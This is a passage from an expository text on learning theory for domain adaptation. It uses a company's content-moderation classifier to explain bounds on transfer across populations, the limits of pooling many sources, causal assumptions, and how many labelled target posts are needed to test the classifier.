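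JS_Y ≤ JS_Z + √(source error) + √(target error)

and the bound follows because (√a + √b)² is at most 2(a + b).

Suppose raters reject 10% of posts in the source and 50% in the target, and the features match perfectly. By the bound, the source and target errors sum to at least 7.3%. With two labels, a simpler count raises this minimum to 40%. The classifier must reject the same share r of posts in both populations, so its error is at least |r − 10%| in the source and |50% − r| in the target. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore gets at least 40% of the target wrong.

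Even when label frequencies are equal, though, the lower bound can be far below the true sum. In the counterexample, half of each population has label 1, and the lower bound is zero while the true sum is 1.

In experiments with three collections of digit images, target accuracy rose within the first 10 iterations of such training and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The collections have different label frequencies, so the decline fits the theorem. But it could also be caused by features that match the wrong classes to each other, as in the counterexample.

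The paper's upper bound, which replaces J with the average difference between the two labelling functions, needs a correction. Zhao and colleagues conclude from it that under covariate shift, matching inputs and a low source error are enough. As printed, the bound covers any predictor class, but the example of the alternating points contradicts it. In world B, the predictor that always answers 0 has no source error, the divergence is tiny and both populations share a labelling function, yet the target error is 100%. The lemma behind the bound applies only to pairs of predictors in the class, so the bound requires the labelling functions to belong to the class too.

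### When more sources do not help

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, examine whether the reliable sources outweigh the rest when there are many sources. They study a case that looks favourable, where the same predictor in H is the best one for every source and for the target, but the learner does not know how informative each source is.

They measure this with a transfer exponent ρ. A source has exponent ρ if a predictor's excess error on the target (its error minus that of the best predictor) is at most a constant times the 1/ρ power of its excess error on the source. In terms of convergence rates, n labels from such a source are worth about n^(1/ρ) target labels. Source labels are as good as target labels when ρ = 1, it takes about 10,000 of them to replace 100 target labels when ρ = 2, and they may be worthless when ρ is infinite.

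The result also depends on label noise, described by a number β between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the correct label is clearly more likely than the wrong one on every input, and pooling all the data is close to optimal. For any β below 1, suppose each source supplies fewer than 2/β − 1 labels, which means at most two when β is 0.5. If there are enough sources, then for every learner there is a problem on which its excess error is at least a constant times n_T^(−1/(2−β)), where n_T is the number of target labels. The learner could have reached this rate from the target labels alone. With no target labels, the excess error stays above a constant. On the same problems, a learner that also has a ranking of the sources by transfer exponent can make the excess error arbitrarily low.

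To see what goes wrong in a simplified case, suppose the only open question is whether one particular post is acceptable. Each source rates the post twice. A hundred reliable sources always give the correct verdict, and a million others toss a coin for each rating. About 250,000 of the coin-tossers say "reject" twice and about as many say "accept" twice, and the difference between these two counts typically varies by about 700. The reliable sources shift it by only 100, so the best possible guess is right about 56% of the time. Someone who knew which source to trust would need only one verdict from it to get the answer.

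With ten labels from each source, far fewer coin-tossers are unanimous by chance, and the best guess is right about 99% of the time. With a billion coin-tossers, that falls back to 53%. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) proves that a version of the theorem holds for any number n of labels per source, provided there are at least n^(nβ/(1−β)) sources. For β = 0.5 and ten labels per source, that is ten billion sources. In the paper's construction, extra sources still reduce the error, but more slowly than they would for a learner who knew which ones to use. It is not known whether far fewer sources can cause the same failure.

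The company's three countries, with thousands of posts each, are far from this regime. A service that learns from a few examples on each of many millions of phones is closer to it. Even there, pooling works if a fixed share of the data comes from informative sources, and an approximate ranking of the sources can be enough. Hanneke and Kpotufe's procedure for using a ranking starts with data from the best source, then pools data from the best two, and so on. For each pool, it finds the predictors whose error is not clearly higher than the lowest, and it returns one that was kept for every pool.

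Some sources may be careless or malicious, which is harder to handle than sources that are merely uninformative. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, suppose that all sources draw m labelled examples each from the same population, and that an adversary then rewrites all the data in a share α of the sources. If α is below one half, a learner can keep the sources that are close in labelled discrepancy to at least half of the others and train on those. For typical classes, its excess error is then of order 1/√(km) + α/√m, where k is the number of honest sources. Merging all the data and ignoring where it came from fails for some problems however large m is. With a fifth of the sources corrupted, the error then exceeds 3% with probability above 1/20. Adding sources cannot replace collecting more data from each, because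 any learner's error can exceed α/(8m) with the same probability, however many sources there are. The filter is a poor fit for the company because if raters in one country honestly judge slang differently, their data looks just like a corrupted source and may be discarded. The trusted target sample that Konstantinov and Lampert use avoids this problem, but it needs labels.

### Guarantees from structural assumptions

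The impossibility theorems allow any target labels consistent with the stated assumptions. Guarantees become possible again if we limit how labels can change between populations. *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf, 2015) derives such limits from causal relationships. For example, a disease causes symptoms, so it can become more common without changing the symptoms it produces.

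| Causal direction | What changes between populations | Method for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Input causes label | Input frequencies | Ordinary training, with reweighting if the class is too simple |
| Input causes label | How inputs lead to labels | Plain average of the source predictors |
| Label causes input | Label frequencies | Distribution-weighted rule |
| Label causes input | Also the inputs that each label produces | Reconstruction from unlabelled target inputs |

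Suppose that at every hospital 80% of patients with some disease have a cough, and 20% of other patients do. If half the patients at a new hospital cough, we can work out without diagnosing anyone that half the patients there have the disease. The method in the last row of the table extends this idea to symptoms that vary between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues assume that, for each label, the target's inputs are a mixture of the sources' inputs with that label, with weights that may differ between labels. With three sources and two labels there are six unknown weights, which the method chooses so that the combined inputs match the target's. If the labels' input distributions also satisfy a linear independence condition, a perfect match recovers the target's label frequencies and the inputs that go with each label.

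Data can show that the mixture assumption is false, but not that it is true. It is false if no weights reproduce the target's inputs. But a cold wave at the new hospital could also make half the patients cough, and the unlabelled records would look the same as if the assumption held. Labelled source data can test a sufficient condition for linear independence, which is that for one label, no source's inputs are a combination of the other sources' inputs.

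The company's more basic problem is that it cannot detect a change in raters' standards from the posts alone. Raters read a post before they judge it, so the input causes the label, and a change in standards does not affect the posts. Under this causal model, the best the company can do is take the unweighted average of the three countries' predictors, which has no guarantee for any particular fourth country.

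In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) allow changes anywhere in the process that generates the data. They note that without further assumptions, infinitely many combinations of inputs and labels fit the same unlabelled target. They assume that a few hidden variables generate each input through a reversible function, that all populations share one causal graph, and that the changes between populations depend on a small number of parameters. Under these assumptions, a learner can separate the hidden causes of the label from its effects and from the other causes of those effects, then use these to work out the target's labels.

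The theorem for n hidden variables requires at least 2n + 1 source populations, plus one for each direct link between hidden variables, and the populations must differ enough from one another. Both image benchmarks in the paper have only three sources, which is enough for a single hidden variable. On one benchmark, the method still beat the strongest earlier method by about a percentage point on average, but the guarantee cannot explain that gain. The company can count its sources, but it cannot observe the hidden variables or check without target labels that the fourth country follows the same graph.

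### Testing on labelled target posts

A direct test needs none of these assumptions. The company fixes its classifier, draws posts at random from the fourth country's traffic, and has local raters label them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, states that with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate on n such posts is within

√( log(2/δ) / (2n) )

of the true error rate. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, n is 738, so about 740 labels are enough. This holds for any classifier, however the company trained it and however strange the target is. The margin covers the worst case, and if the classifier errs on 8% of the 740 posts, a standard confidence interval is only about 2 points wide on each side.

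Learning requires far more target labels than testing does. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a labelled target sample barely reduces the amount of source data a learner needs until the target sample is large enough to learn from on its own. Learning from the target sample alone takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² labels for an excess error of ε. For d = 1,601 and ε = 0.05, this is about 640,000 labels, ignoring constants.

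For the test to be valid, the company must sample posts from ordinary traffic, not from user complaints, for example, and label them by the same process that defines a correct verdict. If that process is a majority vote of five raters, 740 labels take 3,700 ratings. The company must also not use the test posts to choose or adjust the classifier. To compare 20 candidates on the same posts, it needs about 1,340 labels for the margin to hold for all of them at once. The result applies only to the classifier tested and the traffic at the time of the sample, so a change in either requires a new sample.

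The overall error can be low even when the error for one group is high. If a population writes 2% of the posts, a random sample of 740 contains about 15 of them, and the margin for that group is 35 percentage points. The company should therefore draw a separate sample from each population it cares about. About 740 labels from a population give its error to within 5 points. With three populations, about 960 labels from each give all three errors to within 5 points at once, with 95% confidence. The average of these errors, weighted by each population's share of traffic, estimates the overall error.

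When populations judge posts differently, raters from each can label the same sample. The company can then compare the classifier with each population's labels separately and measure how often the populations disagree, which limits how well any single classifier can do. It can also ask raters in a source country to label the fourth country's sample. If the classifier agrees with these raters but not with the local ones, the problem is that the two groups judge posts differently, and more source data will not fix it. If the classifier disagrees with both groups, the cause is probably that the posts are unlike those it was trained on.

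### Leaving out one source at a time

A company without target labels can train on two of its three countries, test on the third, and repeat this for each country. A bad result is a useful warning that takes little effort to get. Good results are much weaker evidence than 740 labels from the target, because thousands of posts from three countries still cover only three populations.

If the fourth country is a random draw from the same pool as the other three, three successful tests rule out, at 95% confidence, only that the classifier fails in more than 63% of the pool's countries. With a 63% failure rate, three successes in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Lowering that limit from 63% to 5% would take 59 sources without a failure. Even these figures are optimistic, because the calculation treats the three tests as independent although their training data overlaps, and because none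 of them tests the classifier that the company will deploy.

Companies also seldom choose new markets at random. They usually expand first into countries that resemble their own, so the source countries may agree with each other more than any of them agrees with the next country. If raters in all three source countries let the joke about a regional accent pass, that verdict will count as correct in every held-out test, and only raters in the fourth country can show that it is wrong there.
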